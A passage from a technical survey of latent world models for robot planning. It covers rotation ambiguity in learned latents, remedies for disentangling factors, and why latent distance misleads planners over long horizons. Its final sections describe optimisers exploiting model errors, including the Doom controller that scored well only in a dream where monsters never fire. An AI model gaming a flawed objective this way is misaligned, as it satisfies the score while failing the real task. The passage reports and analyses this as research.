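The test doesn't isolate the effect of the Gaussian assumption, because several assumptions fail at once. The policy favours two wrist positions near the joint's limits, the two joints move at different speeds, and the shoulder sometimes turns past a full half-circle, where the recorded angle keeps growing but the picture repeats. The researchers also scored every encoder on arm poses drawn from the Gaussian distribution, which put the encoders trained on episodes at a disadvantage. A separate simulation gives cleaner evidence because it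 varied only the shape of the factors' distribution, and linear recovery was highest when that distribution was Gaussian.

To measure the effect on control, they drew a straight line in latent space between the encodings of a start image and a goal image. They replaced each point on the line with the most similar of 10,000 stored frames, then compared the resulting path's length in joint angles with that of the direct route. Over 30 pairs, path lengths for the encoder trained on Gaussian samples were statistically indistinguishable from those of the direct route, while paths for the encoder trained on episodes were longer. Across all the encoders, paths grew shorter as R² rose. The test involved no actions or obstacles, so it evaluates the geometry of the latent space more than a planner's performance.

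Klindt and colleagues recommend training on data that resemble a random walk, but robot recordings mostly show someone pursuing a goal.

### What a rotation does to a goal

Suppose training goes perfectly and only a rotation remains. Let the factors be position and brightness, each scaled to variance 1, and let the rotation be 45 degrees:

z₁ = 0.71 × position + 0.71 × brightness

z₂ = −0.71 × position + 0.71 × brightness

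Distance to an encoded goal survives this, because the state and the goal rotate together:

‖Qs − Qs_g‖² = (s − s_g)ᵀQᵀQ(s − s_g) = ‖s − s_g‖²

For example, if the scene is at (0, 0) and the goal is at (2, 1), the squared distance between them is 5. The goal's latent is (2.12, −0.71), and its squared distance from the scene's latent at (0, 0) is also 5, so the planner does not need Q. However, the planner still uses the latent space's scaling, so an error of one standard deviation in brightness counts as much as one in position, whether or not the user cares about brightness.

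*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) applies the same identity to physical rotations. Its networks are built so that rotating the whole scene rotates the latent by a matching amount, which makes a planner's cost the same for a task and its rotated copy. This gives part of the latent a known geometry if the designer knows the symmetry beforehand and the world has it.

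A goal stated in single latent coordinates mixes position and brightness. Raising z₁ by 1 while holding z₂ fixed raises position by 0.71 and brightness by 0.71, so a robot told to do this would push the object only part of the way and turn up the lamp. Masking a coordinate causes a similar problem. If the user keeps z₁ in the cost and gives z₂ a weight of zero, the cost is half the square of the sum of the position and brightness errors. An object one unit short of its target then has zero cost if the room is one unit too bright.

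Klindt and colleagues' planning theorem draws the line in the same place. It says that planning in the latent space gives the same plan and the same cost as planning with the true factors, as long as the costs don't change under any rotation R:

ℓ(Rs, a) = ℓ(s, a) and ℓ_T(Rs) = ℓ_T(s)

Here ℓ is the cost of each step and ℓ_T is the terminal cost. Read strictly, this condition lets the cost of a state depend only on its distance from the origin. Reaching a goal meets the condition because the goal is a second input that rotates with the state. "Raise coordinate 1" doesn't meet it because it has no second input that rotates.

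The paper also counts weighted sums w·z among the safe objectives if the user writes w in the learned coordinates. The planner will optimise such a sum correctly, but the sum may not be what the user meant. With w = (1, 0), it rewards 0.71 of position plus 0.71 of brightness. To reward position alone, the user needs w = (0.71, −0.71), and can't find those numbers without some information about Q.

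That information has to come from outside the latents' distribution. In this world, the mixtures z₁ and z₂ are independent, Gaussian and equally persistent, just as position and brightness are, so either pair could equally well be the factors.

### Labels and matched pairs

The most direct remedy is to label some examples. If the latent axes differ from the human quantities only by a rotation, very few labels are enough. Two images that differ only in position give the latent direction for position, and that direction is the same everywhere in the latent space. A planner can use it as an offset, or project the difference between the current state and the goal onto it and ignore everything else. But someone has to produce such a pair for every factor that matters, and it is hard to change exactly one thing in a real scene.

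Hua and colleagues use looser pairs, which separate groups of factors instead of single ones. The first block of factors holds what should stay the same within a pair, such as the position of a cube. The second holds what may vary, such as the camera angle and the lighting. After ordinary training the latent is a rotation of everything, which they write in blocks:

z_first = A₁₁ s_first + A₁₂ s_second

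z_second = A₂₁ s_first + A₂₂ s_second

If two images share the first block of factors, their first latent blocks differ by A₁₂ times the change in the second. Training penalises this difference. If the pairs together cover every direction in which the second block can vary, the penalty vanishes only when A₁₂ = 0. Because the full matrix A is a rotation, A₂₁ must then be zero too. Factors can still mix within a block, so this grade lies between a rotation and a relabelling.

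The coverage condition is the method's main drawback. If the camera and the lights always change together in a fixed proportion, some other combination of the two never varies, and the method can't distinguish that combination from the cube's position. The size of each block must also be known in advance.

In a simulation with a frozen encoder, the size of A₁₂ fell from 0.33 to 0.003, while the total information in the latent stayed the same. Shuffling the pairs raised A₁₂ to 1.06, so the drop depends on matching the pairs correctly. Hua and colleagues then trained robot policies to imitate demonstrations of pushing a cube. When the camera was moved, a policy that used only the first block succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 25% for a policy that used ordinary LeJEPA latents. Separating the blocks may explain only part of this improvement, because a policy that used both blocks succeeded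 75% of the time, and the LeJEPA policy was already worse with the camera in its usual place.

### Actions as interventions

A world model already receives actions, which can supply the missing information. Suppose one action moves the object and another dims the lamp. Each action changes only one latent number if each number stands for one factor, but changes both if the numbers are 45-degree mixtures of the two factors.

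Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, made this precise and built a system, A-JEPA, on it. They treat an action as an intervention, an outside change to the rules by which the factors evolve. Under their conditions, each latent number depends on exactly one factor:

zᵢ = rᵢ(sⱼ)

The function rᵢ is invertible but otherwise unknown. Masks therefore work, as do goals of the form "change this and nothing else", but equal steps in zᵢ may not correspond to equal steps in the factor. Unlike Klindt and colleagues' theorem, this one doesn't require Gaussian factors.

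The price is a demanding set of actions. With d factors there must be at least 2d + 1 actions whose effects on the factors' transition probabilities are sufficiently different. The images must also determine the factors completely. In the Gaussian version of the model, the condition concerns two quantities for each factor,

−(sᵢ − fᵢ)/σᵢ² and −1/σᵢ²

where fᵢ is the expected next value and σᵢ the size of the noise. The second quantity doesn't change at all unless the action alters the noise. So the guarantee requires actions that change how predictable each factor is as well as where it goes. An ordinary motor command may not do that, and in TwoRoom, where the same action from the same place always has the same effect, there is no noise to alter.

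The method seems to tolerate some violation of its assumptions. Liu and colleagues scored recovery by matching each factor with one latent number and averaging the correlations. A perfect match scores 1, and two factors mixed at 45 degrees would score 0.71. In simulations, the score rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty. It dropped when actions changed only the expected value or only the noise, and it fell to 0.53 when the observations left out part of the state.

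On TwoRoom, Reacher, Push-T and a task from the OGBench suite, A-JEPA scored higher than LeWorldModel and than PLDM, the planner of Sobal and colleagues. On the OGBench task, a nonlinear probe recovered 98.9% of the variation in the state from PLDM's latents, but PLDM's matching score was only 0.485. Latents can therefore contain nearly all the information about the state even when their individual axes match the state variables poorly.

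### Sparse footprints

A third remedy uses the factors' effects on the image. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) defines the footprint of a factor as the set of observed variables it ever affects. A mixture of two factors generally affects every variable that either factor affects, so mixing makes footprints larger. DSReg keeps a trained encoder frozen and searches for the rotation of its latents with the smallest total footprint.

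Suppose position affects only the observed variable x₁ and brightness only x₂, with a slope of 1 each. The true factors then have two dependencies. Rotating these factors by 45 degrees gives four, each with a slope of magnitude 0.71. The number of dependencies is hard to minimise directly, so DSReg estimates the slopes from neighbouring examples and minimises the sum of their absolute values. That sum is 2 for the true factors and 2.83 for the rotated ones.

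Zheng and colleagues prove that the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers every factor up to relabelling and sign, under three conditions. First, the latent must already be a rotation of the factors, so all the Gaussian assumptions are still needed. Second, no two factors may affect exactly the same set of observed variables, though one factor's set may contain another's, as when the lighting affects the whole picture and an object only part of it. Third, the effects of different factors on the same observed variable must not cancel.

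The last condition excludes more than it seems to. Suppose position and brightness both raise x₁ with a slope of 1, and brightness also raises x₂, for a total of three dependencies. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees produces the mixture "brightness minus position", which has no effect on x₁. The mixed latents therefore also have three dependencies, and counting dependencies can't distinguish them from the original latents. When the slopes are constant, some such cancellation is always possible wherever footprints overlap, so the proof needs slopes that vary from scene to scene.

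The footprint condition can fail in simple worlds too. A factor's footprint includes every variable it affects in any scene. In TwoRoom, the dot can be almost anywhere, so its horizontal and vertical positions each affect nearly all the same pixels. Their footprints in raw pixels coincide, so they can't be separated using the theorem. The same problem arises with two objects that can move around the same table.

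DSReg works well where the conditions hold. On encoders trained from rendered images, it matched a rotation fitted using the true factors as labels. Classical methods that use only the latents' distribution left the latents almost as mixed as before. In simulated tests where a controller could act through only a few latent numbers, DSReg improved control. Predictions from the full latent were unaffected because a rotation loses no information. All the data were simulated or rendered, and nobody has yet tried the method on a physical robot.

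Zheng and colleagues motivate the work with a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving the knife beside it. Even after DSReg, the user has to find out which latent number is the cup's position and which sign means left. The user can normally find both by comparing the latent numbers for two pictures with the cup in different places. The pictures can differ slightly in other ways, because the user only has to see which number changes most.

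## Why distance in latent space can mislead a planner

Even if the encoder has kept every factor, planning towards a goal latent works only if a shorter latent distance means the agent has less left to do in the world. This condition can fail just because the latent space is curved.

Suppose a dot moves along a track, and its latents lie on three quarters of a circle of radius 1, with the goal at one end of the arc. A state θ degrees along the arc from the goal is at a straight-line distance of 2 sin(θ/2) from it. This distance is 2.0 at 180 degrees but only 1.41 at 270 degrees, the far end of the track. Past 180 degrees, moving farther from the goal along the track therefore reduces the distance that the planner minimizes.

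A dot at the far end has a squared distance of 2 from the goal. To reach the goal, it must pass through states with a squared distance of up to 4, and the squared distance drops below 2 only after the dot passes the 90-degree mark. If the planner can't look that far ahead, the best plan it can find is to stay where it is.

### Latent distance in TwoRoom

Singh's reconstruction of LeWorldModel reached 94% of TwoRoom goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (August 2026), Singh looked for the cause.

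The predictor was not the main problem, even though its errors accumulate. Singh rolled it forward on real recordings and compared its error with the error from assuming that nothing moves. The predictor's error was 9% as large at 25 steps, the planner's longest horizon, and still only 19% as large at 75 steps.

Singh then tested the cost without doing any planning, by encoding images of recorded positions and comparing 7,140 pairs.

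| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance nearly stops increasing once the dot is about 80 units from the goal, and it falls beyond 120. The planner's failures fit this pattern. It reached every goal less than 60 units away, but only 6% of those between 100 and 140 units away. In 26 of the 37 failures on distant goals, the dot finished farther from the goal than it had started.

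Singh does not explain the plateau, but its height is a clue. If each of the 192 latent numbers has variance 1, as the regulariser requires, the average squared distance between two unrelated latents is 2 × 192 = 384, or a distance of 19.6. So when two positions are more than about 40 units apart, their latents are roughly as far apart as those of two images picked at random.

The weights that Maes and colleagues released show the same plateau and decline, so the problem doesn't come from Singh's reconstruction. But all this evidence comes from one environment, with one training seed per checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights).

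Two of Singh's early checkpoints, whose predictors received only one action from each block, planned much better over long distances. They reached 80% and 66% of goals 100 steps away, and their latent distance kept rising with true distance. Singh suggests that in these runs, more accurate predictors had worse latent geometry. Four checkpoints can't establish this, because they also differ in action inputs, length of history and pixel scaling. The most accurate predictor also planned better over long distances than the released weights, which reached only 14% of these goals.

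### Why a probe succeeds where distance fails

A linear probe fitted to 350 positions and tested on 150 others recovered the dot's position with an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 units. The latent therefore encodes the position almost perfectly, but the position has very little effect on distance in latent space.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, measured how little. Let δ be the difference between the predicted final latent and the goal latent, and let P project it onto the two directions that a position probe reads. The cost then splits into two parts:

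‖δ‖² = ‖Pδ‖² + ‖(I − P)δ‖²

The position part makes up only 0.5–0.7% of the total distance, less than the 1.0% that its two directions out of 192 would contribute if every direction counted equally. On a test with distant goals, planning succeeded 1.7% of the time with the full distance, 1.7% with the position part removed, and 90.8% with the position part alone.

In TwoRoom, the dot's position determines the whole image, so the other 99% of the distance must depend only on position. It presumably comes from nonlinear functions of position, like those that fill surplus latent dimensions in other models.

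A latent shaped like a coil spring shows how the two findings fit together. Let s be the position and

z = (0.1s, cos s, sin s)

A linear probe can recover s exactly from the first number. But if the goal is at s = 0, a state half a turn away (s = 3.14) has a squared distance of 4.1, while a state a full turn away (s = 6.28) has a squared distance of 0.39. The farther state looks closer because the loops affect distance more than the change along the spring's axis does.

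### Proximity and reachability

Singh kept the encoder and predictor frozen and replaced only the cost function. One replacement uses the probe to decode the position from each latent, then measures the distance between decoded positions. For goals 100 steps away, it raised the success rate from 26% to 88%.

The other replacement is a small network that estimates how many steps separate two latents. Singh trained it on pairs of frames from the same recorded episode, using the number of steps between them as the label, so it needs no position labels. It raised success to 98%. Each figure comes from the same 50 episodes.

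The learned step count works better for planning because it accounts for the wall, even though its correlation with the true straight-line distance is only 0.82, compared with 0.99 for decoded positions. When Singh compared pairs 40 to 60 units apart, the network estimated 35 steps for pairs in the same room and 45 for pairs on opposite sides of the wall. Over all separations tested, the learned step count was 24% higher for pairs on opposite sides of the wall than for pairs in the same room, while ordinary latent distance was 4% lower. The distance between decoded positions does not account for the wall.

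Proximity is how similar two situations look or how small the measured distance between them is, and reachability is how many steps it takes to get from one to the other. Planning depends on reachability. The two nearly agree in an open room, which is why decoded positions work so well in most of TwoRoom, but two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close together and still be many steps apart.

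Recordings show how long the recorded agent took, which may be much longer than necessary. This hardly matters in TwoRoom, where the agent heads straight for the door and then the target. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 there between recorded step counts and shortest-path lengths. Their learned step count raised LeWorldModel's success on distant goals from 7% to 97%, averaged over three trained models, but LeWorldModel never succeeded when the labels were shuffled.

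The training pairs also have to span long stretches of time, because a network trained only on short gaps doesn't learn to rank distant states. When Li and colleagues trained only on pairs up to 50 steps apart, success was 35%, compared with 97.5% for pairs drawn from whole episodes.

### Real and imagined latents

The ranking of Singh's two costs reversed on the weights released by Maes and colleagues. The planner reached 70% of distant goals using decoded positions, 34% using the learned step count, and 14% using the usual cost.

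Singh first trained the step counter on latents of real images, but during planning it scores latents generated by the predictor. With Singh's own weights, the predictor was accurate, so the counter's average error rose only from 12.5 steps on real-image latents to 12.9 on predicted ones. With the released weights, it rose from 10.4 to 18.0.

A linear probe copes better with such drift. If the predictor is off by e, the decoded position is

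W(z + e) + b = (Wz + b) + We

When a linear map W is applied to a latent z that has drifted by e, the resulting error is We, whatever the value of z. A nonlinear network can respond to an unfamiliar latent in ways that its training never constrained.

Singh then trained the counter on imagined latents as well. Its error with the released weights fell to 8.2 steps on imagined latents and 7.4 on real ones, but planning still reached only the 34% above, so the mismatch seems to be only part of the explanation. The imagined training latents came from recorded actions, whereas the planner tries thousands of unrecorded plans, so it may still have produced latents unlike any in the training data. The three models of Li and colleagues show that a learned step count doesn't always have this problem.

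### False basins and the latent manifold

To examine where the planner gets stuck, You et al. (October 2026) placed the dot at each of 1,882 possible positions in TwoRoom, encoded the images and mapped the terminal cost for individual goals. The cost is always low close to the goal, but the maps also contain false basins, regions far from the goal where the cost is much lower than in the surrounding area. In every failed episode, the dot became trapped far from the goal. One run ended 83 pixels from the goal, at a position whose cost was among the lowest 3% on the map.

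For one goal, the planner's cost at every position was compared with the length of the shortest path to the goal. The rank correlation between the two was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole arena.

If only short distances are reliable, a map built from them should still show the rooms correctly. You et al. tried three methods that draw a two-dimensional map from each latent's nearest neighbours, and all three recovered the layout of the rooms, apart from some smooth stretching. Two methods that rely on long straight-line distances or on the directions of greatest variance folded the rooms on top of themselves.

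One proposed cost is the length of the shortest path along the curved latent manifold. On the three-quarter circle, this distance is 3.14 at 180 degrees and 4.71 at 270, so the cost always increases as the state moves away from the goal along the arc. On the coil spring, the distance along the wire grows steadily with s.

### The neighbour-graph cost

Nobody has a formula for LeWorldModel's manifold, so You and colleagues estimate distances along it from recorded images, using a graph that they build once and reuse in every planning cycle.

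1. Encode 5,000 training images, each from a different episode.
2. Link two latents if each is among the other's 15 nearest, and make the link as long as the straight-line distance between them. If the graph has separate pieces, join them across the shortest gaps.
3. Compute the length Dᵢⱼ of the shortest route through the links between every pair of latents vᵢ and vⱼ.
4. During planning, find the four graph latents nearest to the goal g and the four nearest to each predicted endpoint q.
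5. Score the endpoint by the shortest of the 16 resulting routes:

C(q, g) = min (‖q − vᵢ‖ + Dᵢⱼ + ‖vⱼ − g‖)

If q and g are close neighbours, the cost is the straight-line distance between them. The encoder, predictor and search stay the same, and planning takes at most 7% longer.

The results below come from 300 start-goal pairs at each distance. The farthest goals are 75 steps away in TwoRoom and 100 in the other tasks.

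| Task | 25 steps, usual cost | 25 steps, graph cost | Farthest, usual cost | Farthest, graph cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 91% | 100% | 27% | 95% |
| Reacher | 100% | 99% | 81% | 100% |
| Cube | 48% | 58% | 35% | 51% |
| Push-T | 91% | 91% | 13% | 28% |

The cube figures are lower than in earlier tests because You et al. left out pairs that already counted as successes at the start. According to an earlier study they cite, such pairs make up 38% of randomly drawn cube pairs.

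The routes through the graph account for most of the improvement. When You and colleagues kept the same graph latents but replaced Dᵢⱼ with straight-line distances, success on the farthest TwoRoom goals fell from 95% to 41%. Evaluating four times as many candidate plans with the usual cost raised success by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task.

The graph contains no information about time, actions or walls. Its paths avoid crossing the wall in TwoRoom only because latents from opposite sides are usually too far apart to be linked. With half as many latents, one link crossed the wall and success on the farthest goals fell from 96% to 73%, although the smaller graph differed in other ways too. In a graph for a retrained model, two links crossed the wall, and the planner reached 16% of the goals whose routes used those links, compared with 96% of the others. Distance along the manifold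 therefore still measures proximity, and it matches reachability only where the recorded images are dense enough.

### Planning with perfect predictions

The graph cost might help only because it compensates for a poor predictor. To rule this out, You et al. ran every candidate plan in the simulator and encoded the image that actually resulted. This takes a lot of computation, so they used only 100 pairs for each distance and left out Reacher.

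Planning with the graph cost still had a higher success rate than planning with the usual cost in eight of nine comparisons, by 16 to 81 percentage points. On the farthest TwoRoom goals, planning with the graph cost succeeded every time, while planning with the usual cost succeeded 19% of the time. The usual cost had done slightly better with the learned predictor, at 24%.

Perfect predictions can hurt planning because they reproduce the false basins exactly. On TwoRoom goals 25 steps away, planning with the usual cost and perfect predictions failed on 16 pairs, but planning with the learned predictor solved 11 of them. In those 11 cases, the dot guided by perfect predictions had stopped beside the doorway, where moving straight towards the goal first raises the true cost. You et al. suggest that errors in the learned predictor sometimes made the predicted cost of moving on lower than that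 of staying.

### Reshaping the latent space

Another approach is to train the encoder so that ordinary distance works better. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, add a loss that penalises bends in recorded paths. With vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ for the change at each step,

straightening loss = 1 − cos(vₜ, vₜ₊₁)

If a path is straight, its length equals the straight-line distance between its ends. But the loss compares only neighbouring steps, so it barely penalises a slow bend. For example, latents that go round a circle in steps of 5 degrees have a loss of 0.004.

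Straightening still worked well in mazes. Distances in the straightened latent space closely matched the smallest number of steps to the goal, even though the routes in the training recordings were inefficient. In a U-shaped maze with goals 25 steps away, straightening raised success from 44% to 94% when the planner had to commit to one plan. This planner improves a plan by following the slope of the cost, so it is especially sensitive to the cost's shape. Wang and colleagues also built a maze in which touching the right wall teleports the dot to the left side. In the example they show, the planner used the teleport, so the latent distance reflected how the maze works as well as how it looks.

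Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LiND-JEPA*, divide the latent into two parts and require one part to change linearly. For that part, the predictor can only multiply the current latent by a matrix that depends on the action:

ẑₜ₊₁ = K(aₜ) zₜ

In TwoRoom, the resulting latent distance keeps rising over a wider range than LeWorldModel's, and the success rate on goals 100 steps away rose from 22% to 94%. Shen and colleagues also found that latent distance flattens in DINO-WM, so the problem isn't specific to encoders trained like LeWorldModel's.

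Training can also include reachability directly. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes RC-aux, which adds an output R(z, z′, h) that estimates whether the agent can get from z to z′ within h steps. If two states are 20 steps apart in a recording, RC-aux labels the pair reachable for h = 30 and unreachable for h = 10. The network can't fit both labels by checking whether the two images look alike, so it has to learn about time. RC-aux also trains this output on imagined latents. On Wall, a task much like TwoRoom, it raised success from 53% to 84%.

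All three methods require retraining the world model on ordered recordings. Mylonas and Spyropoulos keep the world model frozen and train a small adapter that transforms latents just before the planner compares them. They start the planner close to each goal, where the usual cost is reliable, and train the adapter to give later states in a successful run a lower cost than earlier ones. Then they move the starting positions farther away and repeat. In their two-room world, the success rate for goals in the other room rose from 6 of 25 to 24 of 25. The method requires a success signal and a way to start the agent at chosen positions, which is easy in a simulator but often slow with a real robot.

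### Comparing fewer directions

If position takes up a small part of the latent, the planner could ignore the rest. The projection that Li and colleagues used requires position labels, but Jang and Ryoo found a way to choose directions without any. They fit a single matrix A to recorded latents so that Az approximates the next latent. If the latents have the Gaussian distribution that the regulariser aims for, and the process is linear, the part that A can't predict has covariance I − AAᵀ. This shows how predictable each direction is. The new cost compares latents only along the k most predictable directions, the columns of U_k:

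cost = ‖U_kᵀ(ẑ_H − z_g)‖

This raised success from 60% to 97% in TwoRoom and from 42% to 97% in the U-shaped maze, with a planner that looked twice as far ahead as usual. Klindt and colleagues conclude that the most predictable functions of a factor are its linear ones, so the chosen directions probably contain the axis of the spring and leave out most of the loops.

The user still needs ordered recordings and some trial runs to choose k. On Cube and Reacher, a random set of directions did about as well. The method also did not help a TwoRoom model trained without a regulariser, whose latents were far from Gaussian.

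### Aiming at a nearer target

In *Aim Short to Reach Far*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) keep the usual distance but change the target. They first prove that aiming at the final goal can stall a planner even if its predictions are exact and its search always finds the plan that minimizes its objective.

In their example, the latents lie on the curve (s, s²) and the goal is at s = 2. A plan can increase s by at most 0.625. The squared distance to the goal is

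D(s) = (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)²

At s = −1.5, the latent distance to the goal is 15.3. At s = −0.875, the farthest state a plan can reach from there, the distance is 18.7. Every move increases the distance, so the planner chooses to stand still, and replanning gives the same result every time. The same planner reaches the goal when it is given a series of six nearer targets along the curve.

Anchored Planning takes intermediate targets from recordings. It looks for a recorded segment that starts like the current view and ends like the goal, then aims for the latent five steps into that segment. The planner needs the stored recordings and the approximate number of steps to the goal, which the tests supplied. It needs the step count because the segments have to get shorter as the goal gets nearer. In a variant that chooses among recorded actions, keeping the segment length fixed reduced average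 success from 84% to 10%.

Recorded actions often work without the predictor. Repeating those from the best-matching segment succeeded 82% of the time on Cube and 99% in TwoRoom, whereas planning new actions towards the nearer targets succeeded only 47% of the time on each. On Push-T, planning did better, succeeding 70% of the time compared with 52% for repeating actions. When five extra actions disturbed the starting position, the figures were 65% and 18%.

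### What still fails on Cube and Push-T

The table compares four repairs on distant goals. The first figure in each row is for the same or a similar system without the repair. The tests differ in distance and in the number of steps allowed, so figures from different rows are not directly comparable.

| Repair | Needed beyond the goal image | Steps to goal | Cube | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour graph | Recorded images, in any order | 100 | 35% → 51% | 13% → 28% |
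| Partly linear latent | Retraining on recordings with actions | 100 | 58% → 73% | 16% → 11% |
| Straightening | Retraining on recordings with actions | 50 | not tested | 29% → 33% |
| Nearer targets | Ordered recordings, number of steps to goal | 140–150 | 16% → 47% | 7% → 70% |

The straightening result comes from an encoder trained from scratch. With a frozen encoder and a small trained layer on top, success on Push-T fell from 27% to 24% with straightening. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) also reports clearer gains from straightening LeWorldModel on Cube and TwoRoom than on Push-T.

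Short-sighted objectives work poorly in Push-T because the dot often has to move around the block before it can push the block the right way. In all 89 Push-T successes with nearer targets, the physical error rose at some point before the planner reached the goal. These results also show that the frozen encoder and predictor are good enough for many distant Push-T goals if something else supplies the route.

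Prediction errors account for some of the remaining failures. With perfect predictions, the graph cost's success rate on goals 100 steps away rose from 50% to 74% on Cube and from 28% to 36% on Push-T. You et al. suspect that contact causes many of the rest. An image of a gripper holding a cube is nearly identical to one of a gripper a few millimetres away from it, so their latents may be neighbours in the graph, although the same action can lift the cube only in the first case.

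Contact also creates moves that are hard to reverse. A robot can push a cube off a table in a few steps but may have no way to get it back. Straight-line distance, the neighbour graph and Singh's step count all give the same distance in both directions. A quasimetric is a distance that can differ by direction but still obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) describes a planner that samples several possible outcomes of each plan and averages a learned quasimetric over them.

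Precision is a further problem, even for nearby goals. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a cube-stacking task in which the robot's hand must finish within 2 centimetres of the target. A linear probe's median error for the hand's position was 3.2 centimetres. An extra training loss for that position reduced the error to 0.14 centimetres but did not improve the success rate, which rose from 30% to 35% only when the loss also covered the cube. Similar losses raised success by 3.5 percentage points on Push-T and 3.4 on Cube, with goals 25 steps away. The planner still used the ordinary latent distance in all of these tests, so a precisely encoded position could have little influence on which plan the planner chose.

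## What optimisation does to an imperfect latent goal

A latent goal can rank ordinary plans correctly and still lead a planner to choose a bad plan. The planner executes the plan with the best score, and a plan can score best because it is good or because the model's errors improve its score.

Suppose 300 candidate plans are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The largest of the 300 errors is typically about 2.9 standard deviations, so the highest-scoring plan looks that much better than it is. With 9,000 plans, the number LeWorldModel's planner evaluates in one cycle, the figure is 3.8. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

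Real candidates also differ in quality. If v is the variance of their true quality, e is the variance of the errors, and both are normal and independent, the share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is

v / (v + e)

When v = e, half the lead is real, so evaluating more plans still improves the choice on average, but by less than the increase in score.

Search can make the choice worse if some plans have much larger errors than others. Suppose 270 of the plans are ordinary, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. The other 30 are strange action sequences unlike anything in the recordings. They are actually worse by 3, but their errors are five times as large. The best ordinary plan will look about 2.8 better than average and the best strange plan about 7.2 better, so the planner will nearly always choose a strange plan.

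### From model error to planning error

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a limit on the damage. Let D̂(u) be the predicted latent distance to the goal under plan u, D(u) the distance the plan would really achieve, and g the largest gap between the two over all candidates. The planner picks û, the plan with the lowest predicted distance, while u* is truly the best. Then

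D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g

The middle step holds because û has the lowest predicted distance. Underestimating a bad plan's distance can make the planner choose that plan, but overestimating it does no harm because the planner would reject the plan anyway.

The average prediction error on recordings does not limit g, because the planner also tries plans the recordings don't contain. In the paper's experiments, three models had nearly the same prediction error on Push-T recordings, but planning with them succeeded 78%, 84% and 92% of the time. Across all runs, the rank correlation with success was only 0.02 for prediction error, compared with 0.62 for a measure of accuracy on the states the planner could reach. These figures are rough because they come from two tasks and three seeds per training method.

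Cui and colleagues prove a more favourable result for a variant of the JEPA loss. In a deterministic world, planning over T steps reduces the chance of reaching the goal by at most 2Tc√R compared with the best possible plan. R is the training error for the worst action, and c grows if the starting situation is rare in the data. Low training error therefore ensures good planning only if the error is low for every action, including those that the recordings rarely show.

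### Errors in the predictor, the cost and the latent itself

The bound of 2g compares two latent distances, so it covers only the predictor's errors. The cost can also be wrong if the latent distance ranks real outcomes badly. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these two sources of error by scoring the same 300 plans twice, once using the predicted endpoint and once using the encoding of the image the plan actually produced. It then compared both scores with the physical distance to the goal.

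For LeWorldModel on Reacher, the rank correlation between latent and physical distance to the goal was 0.46 using predictions and 0.98 using real endpoints, so the predictor caused nearly all of the error. On Push-T, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.63, which suggests that the predictor and the latent distance both contributed to the error. On Cube, it was close to zero either way, so a better predictor would not have helped. These plans came from LeWorldModel's own search, which may have made them harder to rank than random plans.

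The size of a prediction error is a poor guide to its effect on how candidates are ranked. If the predictor shifts every endpoint in the same way, the ranking may hardly change. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, Min and colleagues found that most of the error was common to all the candidates. In six of those, correcting only the differences between candidates improved the ranking more than correcting the common error, even though it left more total error. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the common error worked better on two tasks, so the pattern isn't universal.

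A third kind of error arises when the predicted latent, or the goal itself, corresponds to no real situation. The encoder would never produce such a latent, so the distance between the prediction and the goal has no physical meaning. A goal built by adding an offset or averaging several scenes can have this defect before any search begins. A planner can also introduce it by choosing actions that lead the predictor to output latents off the manifold.

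### Goals without a stopping point

When the goal is a latent point, a prediction error can improve a plan's score only until the squared distance reaches zero. A weighted sum w·ẑ has no such limit. Suppose a good plan moves the latent 3 units along w, and a bad plan moves it 1 unit but the model predicts 10. Under the weighted sum, the bad plan scores 10 and the good plan scores 3. If the goal is instead a point 3 units along w, the bad plan's predicted squared distance from it is 49 and the good plan's is 0. A bad plan can still be chosen if its predicted endpoint lands near the goal, but a larger error in the same direction would overshoot.

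Maximising a weighted sum also pushes the planner towards unreal latents. LeWorldModel's regulariser gives real latents a standard deviation of about 1 in every direction. If the distribution were exactly Gaussian, on average fewer than one of the roughly 920,000 frames in the TwoRoom recordings would have a latent more than 5 units along any chosen direction. A planner rewarded for going further along w would soon choose predictions for which the model has no training examples. A cosine score is at most 1, but it doesn't limit how far the latent moves.

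### The Doom experiment

An early case of a controller exploiting a world model involved this kind of open-ended score. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a model of a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

The predictor estimated both the next latent and whether the player would die. A very small controller then learned to play entirely inside this model. An evolutionary algorithm tried many versions of the controller and favoured those that survived longest. A temperature setting controlled how random the model's predictions were.

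| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survives 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. *World Models* (2018), a longer version of the paper, reports that at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters in the model never fire, whatever the player does. Almost any controller would therefore score well at that temperature.

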